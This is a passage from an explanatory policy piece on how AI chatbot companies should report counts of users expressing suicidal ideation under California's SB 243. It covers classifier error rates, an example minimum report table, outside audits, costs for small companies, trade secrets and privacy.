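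These numbers can't measure how much harm a chatbot has caused. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot, and some may feel better afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting their suicidal thoughts. A rising count could mean that a chatbot is making people worse or that more people trust it enough to confide in it. Telling these apart would require comparing similar people who do and don't use the chatbot.

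Regulators can't use the numbers to estimate deaths either. Most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, and a company rarely learns that a user has died. To find out, it would have to match named accounts to death records, which would create the kind of list that an anonymous count avoids.

Ranking companies would be unfair even if their classifiers were equally accurate, because their users differ. A mental health app like Ash will naturally have a higher rate of suicidal users than a homework app, but the homework app is not necessarily safer.

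### A minimum report

A regulator needs more information to interpret a company's figure than SB 243 requires. The table lists the minimum needed, with company A's entries as an example. The error rates are calculated as if reviewers had checked 200 true cases and 20,000 other users.

| Item | Company A's entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Users whose own words express suicidal ideation at Columbia level 1 or above, excluding clear fiction and worry about others |
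| Unit and period | Each user counted once, 4–10 January 2027 |
| Denominator | 1,000,000 logged-in accounts that sent a message that week; business accounts excluded, with their number |
| Share of traffic covered | 92% of messages; voice chats not scanned |
| Result | 6,418 users flagged; corrected estimate 1,500, with an interval of 450 to 2,550 |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 95% (91% to 98%); specificity 99.5% (99.4% to 99.6%); how the reviewers' sample was drawn |
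| Referrals | Number of notices, number of users who received one, and the share of confirmed cases who did |
| Classifier version | Version 3, unchanged since the last report; if changed, results for both versions in the same week |
| Privacy settings | Epsilon 1 per user for this figure, with the total for the year; how many users' conversations staff read; when the markers were deleted |
| Outside audit | Who checked the figures, what they had access to and who paid them |

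The share of traffic a classifier covers is easy to overlook. If A's classifier doesn't process voice chats and people are more open when speaking, A could miss many disclosures. Its measured sensitivity wouldn't change, because reviewers would have checked only text.

The interval is wide mainly because specificity is uncertain. With the same number of reviewed users, B's interval would be narrower, at about 940 to 2,060. B's classifier is therefore better for counting suicidal users, though much worse at finding them, so a report needs to include both the estimate and the sensitivity. A could narrow its interval to roughly 1,300 to 1,700 with a stratified audit in which reviewers check 1,000 flagged and 20,000 unflagged users.

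The outside auditor should draw the reviewers' sample, relabel some of the conversations and confirm the number of accounts. California may soon have more qualified auditors. WilmerHale reports that two other laws from 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, make California the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a state-recognized system for auditing AI. SB 1119's audits cover child safety, but the same auditors could check referral counts at little extra cost.

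Companies can publish all of this now, but California would have to amend SB 243 before they could include it in their yearly report to the state.

### Cost, small companies and trade secrets

The cost would be modest for a large company, though TechNet's objection to it is reasonable. Labeling a week of messages from a million users would cost about $27,000 at the price reported in *Beyond the Flag*. Reviewing 21,000 users at two minutes each would take 700 hours, or about four months of one person's work. A company could do both once a year and publish raw counts in between.

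The burden is much heavier for small companies. An app with 20,000 users and about 30 cases would have to review every user to measure its classifier's sensitivity, and the result would still be imprecise. During the debate on SB 1119, the American Innovators Network, a business group, argued that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on startups. Small companies could instead report their number of users and referrals, review every flag, and state the error rates measured by their classifier's supplier. Those rates might not hold for their own users, so a regulator should treat the figures as approximate.

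Exemptions for companies should depend on their number of flagged users, not their total number of users. If 1% of a mental health app's 50,000 users were suicidal, it would have 500 cases, more than the 450 that a general chatbot with 300,000 users would have at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A classifier's error rates don't reveal how it works, and Slingshot AI published its whole rubric. Few suicidal users would study a rubric to evade detection, as spammers or fraudsters would, although some who fear an alert might. Companies have a better case for keeping their user numbers secret, especially small companies with competitors. The state could accept those numbers in confidence and publish only the percentages, along with the auditor's statement that the underlying numbers are correct.

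The Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies may have to monitor conversations and retain sensitive information to comply with laws like California's SB 243. This is a fair criticism of the duty to detect and refer suicidal users, but California already imposes that duty. A company that must already run a classifier for referrals can count the results without keeping any further record of who was flagged. A regulator that demands error rates should also limit how many conversations reviewers may read to measure them.
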